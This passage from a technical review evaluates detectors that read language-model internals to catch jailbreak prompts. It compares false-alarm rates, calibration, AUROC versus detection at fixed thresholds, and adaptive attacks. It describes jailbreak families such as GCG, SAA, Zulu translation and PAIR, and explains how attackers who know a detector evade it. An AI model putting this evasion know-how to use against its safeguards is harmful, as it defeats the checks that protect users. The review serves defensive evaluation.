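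Detection was better at the last token before the reply. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. It then caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. However, the gain tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the researchers' search for standard refusal phrases had missed. This kind of score can catch prompts that the model nearly refused, but it is of little use against a jailbreak that the model is fully willing to answer.

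### OR-Bench prompts and the three families

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested detectors from all three families on the same 500 OR-Bench prompts, which look malicious but are benign. They set each detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on ordinary instructions and used GCG attacks as the malicious test set. They also repeated the test after adding OR-Bench prompts, labelled benign, to the older detectors' training data.

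| Detector | Family | FPR on OR-Bench, no such examples | TPR, no such examples | FPR on OR-Bench, with examples | TPR, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Rule | 6% | 83% | 4% | 80% |
| GradSafe | Rule | 9% | 71% | 8% | 67% |
| Gradient Cuff | Rule | 12% | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| HSF | Classifier | 32% | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| SaP | Classifier | 3% | 73% | 1% | 41% |
| MTK | Anomaly detector | – | – | 2% | 95% |

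Zhang and colleagues say false alarms rose sharply for most detectors, but of those in the table, only HSF clearly shows such a rise. False alarms roughly doubled for GradSafe and Gradient Cuff, hardly changed for HiddenDetect, and fell slightly from 4% for SaP. Zhang and colleagues ran HSF on the last token alone, although its designers chose seven tokens for Llama 2.

Using a language model to judge the text doesn't guarantee success either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SelfDefend flagged 55% of the OR-Bench prompts and 4% of ordinary ones, with the now outdated GPT-3.5 as the judge.

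From OR-Bench, Zhang and colleagues used only the prompts that the model had answered. They argued that no internal detector could let through a prompt that the model treats as harmful, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that detectors that read the end of the user's text could. The restriction is reasonable in practice, because a user loses little if the detector blocks a question that the model would refuse anyway. But it makes the test easier for detectors that measure refusal, such as HiddenDetect, by excluding the harmless prompts on which they would probably do worst.

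Using GCG attacks is also a problem, because GCG appends a string of odd tokens to the prompt. A detector that recognised only such strings would catch every attack and pass every OR-Bench prompt without measuring intent. MTK's results on ten attack families are better evidence, because several of those attacks use fluent text and the benign test prompts again included some from OR-Bench.

MTK has no figures in the "no such examples" columns because 200 of its 800 benign anchors came from OR-Bench. The same model wrote all the OR-Bench prompts from similar instructions, so a new one is likely to have some of those anchors as close neighbours, which lowers its rank and makes a false alarm less likely. A fair comparison therefore uses the older detectors' results after they had also received OR-Bench examples. SaP then had the lowest FPR, 1%, but the five-prompt difference from MTK could easily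 be due to chance. MTK's advantage is that it caught 95% of the attacks at a similarly low FPR, while SaP caught 41%.

A test of MTK without OR-Bench anchors would show how much they help. The closest experiment took all the benign anchors from a single dataset of ordinary instructions or conversations. The AUROC on Llama 2 averaged 0.880, compared with about 0.94 for the usual mixture. The missing OR-Bench prompts and the lack of variety may each explain part of that drop.

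Adding examples affected the older detectors differently. HiddenDetect's TPR and both of its FPRs fell by two or three percentage points, which is what a slightly higher threshold would do. SaP's FPR on ordinary prompts stayed at 4% while its TPR dropped by 32 points, so its new boundary let through many attacks that the old one had caught. Zhang and colleagues take such losses as evidence that the older detectors' features are at fault, which seems right for SaP and HSF.

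The results don't rank the families, because detectors within a family differ too much. HSF and SaP are both classifiers, yet one flagged ten times as many OR-Bench prompts as the other. The anomaly detectors differ just as widely on models that take images, where Zhang and colleagues used harmless but alarming combinations of text and image:

| Detector | Family | Flagged on LLaVA | Flagged on Qwen-VL |
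|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Rule | 23% | 12% |
| JailDAM | Anomaly detector | 27% | 21% |
| MTK | Anomaly detector | 1% | 7% |

MTK also had an advantage here because 50 of its 300 benign anchors came from the same collection as the test prompts. HiddenDetect's rate was low on text but not on images. The rules had the narrowest range on text, from 6% to 12%, but that test had no refused prompts.

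A detector's false alarms depend more on the examples used to build it than on whether it is a threshold, a classifier or an anomaly detector. All five older detectors raised fewer false alarms once they had OR-Bench examples. With XSTest's matched pairs, Tsatsos's probes clearly outperformed the text-only classifier, but their lead shrank on three of the four models when the prompts came from OR-Bench. Examples from one source therefore do only a limited amount to prevent false alarms on harmless prompts from another.

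## False alarms on real traffic and attacks missed at a fixed threshold

Thresholds also transfer poorly from one source of prompts to another. A threshold that flags 5% of one set of benign prompts may flag a quarter of another, and raising it to reduce false alarms can make the detector miss whole categories of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues measured both effects in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four internal-signal detectors from the three families: the rules GradSafe and HiddenDetect, a logistic-regression probe, and the anomaly detector MTK. For comparison, they also tested a perplexity filter, which needs only the text.

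The attacks came from the twelve families of jailbreak prompts that Zhang and colleagues released with MTK, three of which are versions of PAP. Nobody adapted these prompts to the detectors, so the results measure how well each detector catches attacks that are already public.

The TPR in this study is the share of attack prompts flagged, whether or not the attacks would have worked. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful help someone could act on. So a missed prompt in the results below often doesn't lead to a harmful answer.

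### The data behind a decision

Let s(x; R) be the score of prompt x when the designer built the detector from reference data R, and let C be the calibration data. With a false-positive budget of α, the decision takes two steps:

τ(R, C) = the (1 − α) quantile of s(c; R) over all prompts c in C

flag x if s(x; R) > τ(R, C)

Changing C moves only the threshold, so every prompt keeps its score and the AUROC stays the same. Changing R can alter every score, including those of the calibration prompts, so the threshold moves as well.

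R is the bank of 1,600 anchors for both MTK and the probe, and a few reference prompts for GradSafe. Published results usually use one choice of R and one of C, so readers can't tell how much either choice affected the results.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues set every threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training models. They then measured the FPR on two sets of 500 benign prompts from real users. One set came from *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which was sampled from a public demonstration of Vicuna in March and April 2023. The other came from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a million conversations collected by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts.

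On Dolly prompts that had played no part in the calibration, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%. It also caught 39 of 42 GCG prompts on Llama 2, or 93%, which agrees well with the 95% that Zhang and colleagues report. The same thresholds gave these FPRs on ToxicChat:

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
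| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had a false positive rate (FPR) above 5%, though HiddenDetect on Llama 3 was barely above it, at 5.2%. A threshold estimated from 200 prompts won't give a rate of exactly 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, and 16 of the 20 results are higher than that.

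Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak phrases changed little, so attacks hidden among the "benign" prompts weren't the main cause of the false alarms. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on Dolly, so the number of calibration prompts wasn't the cause either.

For MTK and the probe, part of the reason is that 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts also came from Dolly. New Dolly prompts resemble them and get low scores, which sets the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. This can't explain the results for GradSafe or the perplexity filter, which don't use Dolly prompts to compute their scores. Real users' prompts probably differ from curated instructions in ways that affect almost any score. The internal signals do contain such differences. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier trained to identify which dataset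 a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time.

Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, although not perfectly. An operator should therefore calibrate on real traffic, preferably from the service the detector will protect, but the detector then misses many more attacks. With a threshold set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's average TPR on Llama 2 dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%, and it caught 18 of the 42 GCG prompts instead of 39. The earlier threshold, however, had flagged almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

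Detectors that read only text can also perform worse on new data than their developers reported. The developers of PromptGuard, a small text classifier, reported a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1% for prompt injections. *PromptShield* (2025) tested it on different data and measured a TPR of 22.8% and an FPR of 2.9%. It describes even that FPR as too high for practical use.

### How a high AUROC can hide a missed attack family

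Recalibrating MTK on ToxicChat brought its FPR on new ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The table gives its AUROC, and its TPR at the recalibrated thresholds, for five attack families. SAA adds a suffix to the request, Zulu translates it into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves a long template around it, DrAttack splits it into parts, and PAIR has another language model rewrite it.

| Attack family | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
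|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

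On Llama 3, MTK ranked SAA prompts above benign ones in about 92% of pairs but flagged only one of the 500. An invented example shows how this can happen. Take 100 benign prompts and ten prompts from each of two attack families, and sort them all from the lowest score to the highest:

| Position in the ranking | Benign prompts | Clustered attack | Spread-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 60 | – | – |
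| ↓ | – | – | 2 |
| ↓ | 32 | – | – |
| ↓ | – | 10 | – |
| ↓ | 3 | – | – |
| ↓ (the threshold for a 5% FPR lies between this row and the one above) | 5 | – | – |
| Highest scores | – | – | 8 |

Each prompt in the clustered family scores higher than 92 of the 100 benign prompts, so the AUROC for that family is 0.92. In the spread-out family, two prompts score higher than 60 benign prompts and the other eight score higher than all 100, which also gives 0.92. At a 5% FPR, the detector catches none of the clustered family and 80% of the spread-out family. At an 8% FPR, the detector catches the entire clustered family.

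A detector can have an AUROC of up to 0.95 and still catch no attacks at a 5% FPR, because all the attacks may score just below the top 5% of benign prompts. At a 1% FPR, the limit is 0.99. Readers tend to expect a higher TPR because they imagine the scores of attacks and benign prompts as two smooth bell curves. With bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would imply a TPR of about 63% at a 5% FPR.

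SAA on Llama 2 behaves much like the clustered family. When the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, MTK's TPR jumps from 11.4% to 100%, so a slightly different calibration sample could determine whether MTK misses most of these attacks or catches nearly all of them. The miss on Llama 3 is less sensitive to the calibration sample.

The 500 released SAA prompts all contain the same request, so they are narrow evidence by themselves. Tehabsim and colleagues built another 850, each with a different request, and MTK flagged 11.2% of them on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. With the suffix removed, it flagged 93.5% on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3. The suffix doesn't change what the user wants, so the score on the Llama models depends on more than intent. Tehabsim and colleagues didn't tune the suffixes to the new requests, so some of these prompts may not work as jailbreaks.

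Other detectors missed SAA because their scores ranked its prompts poorly against benign ones. On Llama 3, the probe had an AUROC of 0.586 and HiddenDetect one of 0.090, and neither caught any SAA prompts at the 5% threshold. When a detector ranks attacks well but still misses them, allowing somewhat more false alarms or slightly changing the score may recover them. But with HiddenDetect on Llama 3, an SAA prompt scores below 91% of benign prompts on average, so no threshold is useful and the designer needs a different score.

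Internal detectors often rank attacks above harmless prompts but still miss most of them at a fixed threshold. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. Leaving out SAA reduces this to nine, and Zulu accounts for eight of those. Translated requests are supposed to be easy for a detector that reads meaning instead of words. One likely reason for the misses is that these small models understand Zulu poorly, so their hidden states may contain little of the request.

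Detectors that read only text also miss attacks at a fixed threshold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) fixed one threshold for each of three text-based prompt injection detectors, then varied the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, and the detectors' scores indicated near-certainty that the missed attacks were harmless.

### Detection at a 1% budget

Many operators can't afford to flag 5% of their harmless traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a 1% budget, again setting thresholds on ToxicChat. The table gives the mean TPR over the twelve families, first at 5% and then at 1%:

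| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 57.0% / 12.5% | 74.2% / 17.4% | 60.8% / 16.0% | 55.4% / 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 70.5% / 36.3% | 68.3% / 41.6% | 50.6% / 28.6% | 40.3% / 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 69.7% / 22.0% | 64.6% / 20.0% | 35.0% / 17.8% | 41.0% / 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 48.8% / 7.9% | 8.5% / 1.2% | 9.4% / 0.8% | 52.9% / 26.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 25.2% / 17.1% | 23.3% / 16.0% | 21.3% / 12.3% | 12.1% / 8.5% |

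The best internal detector caught 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest mean AUROC of any detector in the study, 0.962 on Llama 3, but caught only 17.4% of attacks on that model. The simple probe, trained on the same 1,600 prompts, caught more attacks than MTK at this false-alarm budget on three of the four models.

Researchers in other areas of security have already changed how they report results for this reason. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attempts to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. They found that most earlier methods performed poorly at an FPR of 0.1% or less, and argued that researchers should report the TPR at such rates instead of average accuracy.

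The perplexity filter has a low average detection rate, but it flagged every SAA prompt on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, even at the 1% false-alarm budget. MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and the probe caught almost none of them on those models. An operator worried about strange suffixes would gain more by adding this text filter than by replacing one internal detector with another.

Zhang and colleagues report a more favourable figure for MTK, a TPR of 74% at a 1% FPR, but only for GCG attacks. At a 0.1% FPR, the TPR falls to 19%, and they acknowledge that all the methods they compared perform poorly at that level.

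The table isn't a reliable ranking of the detectors, because scores can depend heavily on implementation. Tehabsim and colleagues used the official version of GradSafe only for Llama 2 and wrote their own ports for the other models. They also adapted HiddenDetect, using layers 16 to 29 on every model. GradSafe's mean AUROC on Vicuna was 0.806 in this study but 0.380 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and its AUROC for SAA on Vicuna was 0.930 compared with 0.012. Different benign prompts may explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, so the reversals in the earlier comparison may partly reflect how the testers implemented GradSafe. All four models are also small, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

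A strict budget also needs more calibration data than most studies use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out the minimum. Suppose a designer sets the threshold at the highest score among m benign calibration prompts. The true FPR exceeds α only if all m prompts happen to come from the lower-scoring part of the traffic, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability below δ, the designer needs

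m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, this formula gives 59 prompts for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, so the usual 200 are too few to certify a 1% threshold at that confidence level. The prompts must also be independent and come from the same kind of traffic as the detector's later input.

Gao's own experiments show how badly a detector can perform without these conditions. One monitor, which predicted whether an AI agent would follow an instruction planted in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.922. Yet at a threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. At a target rate of 10%, two monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, which makes false alarms add up. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks, the chance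 of at least one is 40%. An operator who checks every message therefore has to set the target false-alarm rate for the whole conversation.

### Changing the reference prompts

Zhang and colleagues found that MTK's AUROC stayed high when they varied the source of its anchors, and concluded that the detector was robust to this choice. Tehabsim and colleagues also found little variation in the average AUROC, but individual families behaved very differently.

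They ran MTK with about 50 random seeds per model. The seed determines which anchors the program draws, which attack prompts it tests and how the isolation forest grows. In every run, at least one sizeable attack family had a TPR below 20% at the 5% budget. On Mistral, the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, even when they changed only the anchors. The median over the 50 seeds was 30%, so the 100% in the earlier table came from a favourable seed.

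The seeds in the released code ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on Llama 2. Randomly chosen seeds would almost never rank so high, and Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about the reason. Since the average AUROC varies little between seeds, the choice probably had only a small effect on Zhang and colleagues' headline averages.

Random draws don't show which anchors make the difference, so Tehabsim and colleagues also made a controlled change. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful anchors with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other harmful requests from the original source. Each time, they refitted the forest and recalibrated the threshold. The table gives the TPR for SAA first and the mean TPR for the other eleven families second, averaged over three banks of anchors:

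| Anchors replaced with | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Other harmful requests | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-like prompts | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new anchors raised the TPR for SAA from about 1% or less to 100% and lowered the average TPR for the other families by six to seven points. On Llama 2, the average for the other families fell by about five points, but it fell as much in the control, so the SAA-like prompts may not be the cause. The change also removes one of MTK's advantages, because the detector now needs examples of jailbreaks.

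MTK's features help explain the improvement. On the two Llama models and Vicuna, SAA prompts look more benign than real benign prompts because fewer harmful anchors rank ahead of their benign neighbours. An isolation forest can flag these low counts, but is less likely to when the values have a floor and a long upper tail.

Suppose five benign prompts have feature values of 8, 10, 12, 15 and 95 at some layer. The first random cut separates 95 from the rest in 92% of cases and 8 from the rest in only 2%. A new prompt with a value of 5.5, the lowest possible, follows the same path through the tree as the prompt with 8, so it also takes several cuts to isolate. The forest therefore gives it a lower anomaly score than the benign prompt with 95. This probably explains why the AUROC is high while the TPR is near zero: SAA prompts get higher anomaly scores than most benign prompts but lower scores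 than the few with very high counts, and those few determine the threshold. Harmful anchors that resemble SAA raise the counts of SAA prompts, which moves them to the high end, where the forest isolates outliers quickly.

On Mistral, the change lowered the TPR for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families to 9.5%. SAA prompts on Mistral already had higher counts than benign prompts, so there was no low count to correct. The new anchors may have ended up close to ordinary benign prompts and raised the threshold for everything, but Tehabsim and colleagues didn't establish the cause. The released code for Mistral also compares each prompt's hidden states with anchor states from an adjacent layer, so this model may be a special case.

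Even a few faulty anchors can affect a detector's AUROC. Llama 2's harmful anchors included three misformatted fragments that happened to lie close to SAA prompts. Over 50 draws, the AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the bank contained more of these fragments (Spearman's ρ = 0.83), and replacing them lowered it. Part of the detector's apparent ability to rank SAA on Llama 2 therefore came from dataset errors. Tehabsim and colleagues showed this only on Llama 2.

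### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also fail when the model changes, even if the traffic stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public models and set their thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. They applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models, in 18 comparisons covering 16 updates.

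The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, which involved different kinds of update and a different input format, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and an existing set of AUROC-based criteria for outdated probes flagged none of the 18.

If an update adds 0.3 to every prompt's score, the order of the prompts doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC. But all benign prompts that used to score less than 0.3 below the threshold now exceed it. An operator who monitors only the AUROC won't notice these false alarms until users complain.

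Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which required no new labels. This brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine of the first comparisons. The correction applies to prompts like the stored ones, so if users' habits have changed since those prompts were stored, the operator also needs fresh prompts.

### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

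Suppose a service receives one million prompts, and one in a thousand is an attack. At a nominal 5% false positive rate, MTK on Llama 2 has an average true positive rate of 57%, so it would catch 570 of the 1,000 attacks. It would also flag 49,950 of the 999,000 benign prompts. Its precision would be 1.1%, with 570 real attacks among about 50,500 alarms.

If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, the general formula is

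precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this formula to several results from Tehabsim and colleagues. The first row uses the FPR measured on ToxicChat, and the others use the nominal budgets.

| Detector and threshold | FPR | TPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK on Llama 2, set on Dolly | 23.6% | 96.5% | 965 | 235,764 | 0.4% |
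| MTK on Llama 2, set on ToxicChat | 5% | 57.0% | 570 | 49,950 | 1.1% |
| MTK on Llama 2, set on ToxicChat | 1% | 12.5% | 125 | 9,990 | 1.2% |
| Linear probe on Llama 3, set on ToxicChat | 1% | 41.6% | 416 | 9,990 | 4.0% |

Lowering MTK's allowed false positive rate from 5% to 1% removes four fifths of the false alarms but also nearly four fifths of the detections, so the share of alarms that are real attacks barely changes. A strict threshold helps the probe more because it scores more of the attacks above nearly all benign prompts.

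Published precision figures look much better than precision on real traffic because the test sets contain a far larger share of attacks. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 94% for MTK at a 5% FPR, on a test set in which half the prompts were attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that the precision of a text-based prompt-injection detector falls from 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is.

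The share of prompts that are attacks varies between services. In ToxicChat, 1.75% of prompts were jailbreaks, and at that rate MTK's precision with the 5% budget would be about 17%. But those prompts came from a research demonstration in spring 2023, which probably attracted many people who wanted to test its limits, and customers of a bank's chat assistant have less reason to do that.

Security engineers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and had an FPR of one in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms would be real. He concluded that false alarms limit what a detector can do more than missed intrusions, because staff who see mostly false alarms learn to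 ignore all alarms.

In the example of a million prompts, a detector with a TPR of 57% would need an FPR of about 0.06% for half its alarms to be real. None of the internal detectors in Tehabsim and colleagues' study comes close to this. A precision of 1% is still workable if an alarm only sends the prompt to a second, more accurate classifier, as in Anthropic's cascade. The second classifier can clear most of the 49,950 harmless prompts, but it never receives the 430 attacks that the first detector missed.

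## How each family fails when the attacker knows the detector

Some of the attacks in the previous section got through, although none was designed to evade a particular detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the prompt using knowledge of the detector. The same prompt must get past the detector and get a harmful answer from the model.

### What the attacker can see

How hard this is depends on the attacker's access to the detector:

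- With full access, the attacker has the model's weights, the detector's code, its reference data and its threshold, and can calculate how a change to the prompt would alter the score.
- With score-only access, the attacker can submit prompts and read their scores but can't see how the detector computes them.
- With yes-or-no access, the attacker learns only whether the detector blocked the prompt.

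Customers of a commercial chat service can at best learn whether the detector flagged a prompt. Even that is often unclear, because a refusal may come from the model itself rather than the detector. Anthropic's red-teamers were in roughly this position. An attacker can realistically have full access when running an open model with a published detector, and would also have it if a company's weights and code leaked.

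Keeping the detector's details private offers limited protection. Zhang and colleagues have published MTK's code, and its anchors come from public datasets, so an operator who runs MTK on an open model with the same kind of anchors can keep little secret from an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues tested only attackers with full access. A detector that withstands the best possible attack with full access will also withstand attackers who know less. But a good result is weaker evidence than a poor one, because testers try only the attacks they think of, and someone else may find a better one.

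### Counting the attacks that get through

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the model gives a harmful answer. The evasion success rate (eASR) combines it with the detector's TPR:

eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR)

For example, Zhang and colleagues' attack on MTK got harmful answers from Llama 2 in 72% of attempts, and MTK flagged 76% of the prompts. The eASR is 0.72 × 0.24 = 0.17.

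TPR alone can make a detector look worse than it is. In another version of the same test, MTK flagged only 29% of the prompts, but the attack worked in only 21% of attempts. The eASR was 0.15, slightly better for the defender than in the first example.

Zhang and colleagues describe eASR as the probability that an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes detection, but their formula gives that probability only if the two events are independent. If 72 of 100 prompts get a harmful answer and 24 go undetected, the formula gives 17 prompts that do both, but the true number could be anything from 0 to 24. The independence assumption matters less for a detector that misses nearly everything. If 81 prompts get a harmful answer and 96 go undetected, at least 77 must do both.

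### The June 2026 test

Zhang and colleagues modified GCG into a separate adaptive attack for each of five detectors and ran the attacks on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. They set the thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 Dolly prompts. For comparison, the third column gives the TPR from their earlier test with ordinary GCG attacks, which appears to have used Llama 2.

| Detector | Family | TPR, ordinary GCG | TPR, adaptive, Llama 2 | TPR, adaptive, Vicuna | eASR, Llama 2 | eASR, Vicuna |
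|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Rule | 83% | 4% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | Rule | 71% | 12% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| HSF | Classifier | 38% | 28% | 0% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| SaP | Classifier | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| MTK | Anomaly detector | 95% | 76% | 85% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The four older detectors had an average eASR of 0.60 on Llama 2 and 0.88 on Vicuna. In six of the eight cases, they flagged a smaller share of the attacks than of the benign prompts, so lowering the threshold would probably add many false alarms before it caught many attacks.

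HiddenDetect shows the clearest effect of adaptation. In Zhang and colleagues' large comparison, it had an AUROC of 0.954 against ordinary GCG on Vicuna but caught none of the adaptive attacks. GradSafe, HSF and SaP also caught none on Vicuna, but their results are less informative because they were already weak against ordinary GCG on that model, with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.60.

HSF caught 28% of attacks on Llama 2 when the attacker knew the detector, the best result among the older detectors, but it had caught only 38% of ordinary attacks. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the drop was so small. Its eASR was 0.48, so nearly half of all attempts still produced a jailbreak that it didn't detect.

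For each detector, Zhang and colleagues report the version of the attack with the highest ASR, which may not be the one with the highest eASR. This makes no difference where the TPR is zero, because the reported version's eASR then equals its ASR, and no other version can have a higher eASR. The difference is small for MTK on Llama 2, where the highest eASR among the versions they tried was 0.19, compared with 0.17 for the reported version. They didn't publish the other versions for Vicuna.

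### Why the detectors fail in different ways

The five detectors differ in signal, layer and training data as well as family, so this test can't show which difference mattered. The explanation below is based on how the detectors work, and no experiment has tested it in isolation.

A rule checks one quantity, so an attacker who knows that quantity can evade the rule by keeping it low. HiddenDetect's quantity is also closely related to refusal, so a prompt that produces a weaker refusal signal is both harder to detect and less likely to be refused. Evading the detector and jailbreaking the model may therefore make each other easier. Consistent with this, the attack on HiddenDetect had the highest ASR of the five on Llama 2, at 81%, while the attack on GradSafe had the lowest, at 57%. Evading GradSafe may have reduced the attack's ASR more, but Zhang and colleagues don't give the ASR of the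 ordinary attack, which is needed to measure the reduction.

HiddenDetect reads fourteen layers, although Zhang and colleagues attribute its failure to reading only one. The extra layers didn't help, probably because the detector checks all of them for the same refusal words.

A classifier can use more of the hidden state than a rule can, but its training constrains it only where it had examples. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a prompt at (−12, 5) is 13 units from the benign average and unlike any benign prompt. The jailbreak classifier lets it pass because its score, −12 + 4 × 5 = 8, is just below the cut-off of 8.5. The rule and the harmful-request classifier also let it pass, because x₁ is low. The anomaly detector flags it because the squared distance, 169, exceeds the threshold of 5.99.

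A flat boundary leaves an unbounded region unflagged. Adding more planes, as SaP does, removes parts of that region. But enclosing an area in two dimensions takes at least three straight lines, and enclosing a region in 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,097 planes. SaP used up to forty. Its encoder bends the planes, so this count doesn't apply exactly, but Zhang and colleagues give much the same reason for its failure, which is that a prompt can satisfy every condition and still vary a great deal.

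To evade an anomaly detector, a prompt has to look ordinary in every feature the detector reads while still making the model give a harmful answer. MTK checks every layer, so a prompt that looks benign in the last layers can still stand out in the middle ones.

An attacker needs to make a prompt look normal only in the features that enter the score. LCF reduces each layer to a single number, and MTK reduces each to an average position in a list. FrameShield, the detector by Farzam and colleagues, ignores the directions in which benign prompts vary most. A prompt can therefore be highly unusual in ways these detectors don't measure.

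An anomaly detector's security also depends on how tightly it draws the boundary around benign prompts, but a tighter boundary causes more false alarms. Suppose a detector reads one number from each of 32 layers, and that for benign prompts these numbers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. To flag 5% of benign prompts, it must accept everything within 6.8 units of the average. To flag only 1%, it must extend that radius to 7.3 units. The radius grows by less than a tenth, but in 32 dimensions the volume inside grows about tenfold. A lower false-alarm rate can therefore leave an attacker much more room, although volume doesn't directly measure how easily an attacker can get inside the boundary.

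### How far MTK's result can be trusted

MTK's result fits this explanation, but the researchers who designed MTK also designed the attacks on it. They used one base attack and two models, neither of them recent. They tested no other detector fitted to benign prompts, so the result is little evidence about anomaly detectors in general.

Of the older internal-signal detectors in its comparison table, the paper credits only Gradient Cuff with handling adaptive attacks. The five detectors it attacked did not include Gradient Cuff or the two older anomaly detectors that the table marks as not robust, Learning to Detect and JailDAM.

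A more serious limitation is that MTK's score has no usable gradient. Suppose the nearest benign anchor is 5.0 units from a prompt and the nearest harmful one is 5.3. If the prompt changes so that the distances become 5.1 and 5.2, the anchors stay in the same order and the score doesn't change. The attackers therefore had to use substitutes for the score, whereas they could target the older detectors' scores more directly.

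This leaves two explanations for MTK's high TPR, and the test results don't show which is correct. Harmful prompts that look benign to MTK at every layer may be rare or nonexistent. Or they may be common, and the substitutes may have been a poor guide for finding them. MTK would hold up against an attacker with a better method only if the first explanation is correct.

MTK's TPR also varied widely, from 29% to 100% across the 27 versions of the attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on Llama 2. They highlight the average of 85%, but that includes six versions in which the attack never got a harmful answer and MTK flagged every prompt. Detecting attacks that don't work shouldn't count towards a detector's robustness, and without those six versions the average is 81%.

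Zhang and colleagues describe a test with 500 attack prompts, but they may have used only about 21 per version. The paper doesn't confirm this estimate, which is based on 16 of the 19 TPRs below 100% matching multiples of 1/21 after rounding. If it is right, MTK's 76% on Llama 2 means it caught 16 of 21 prompts, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 89%.

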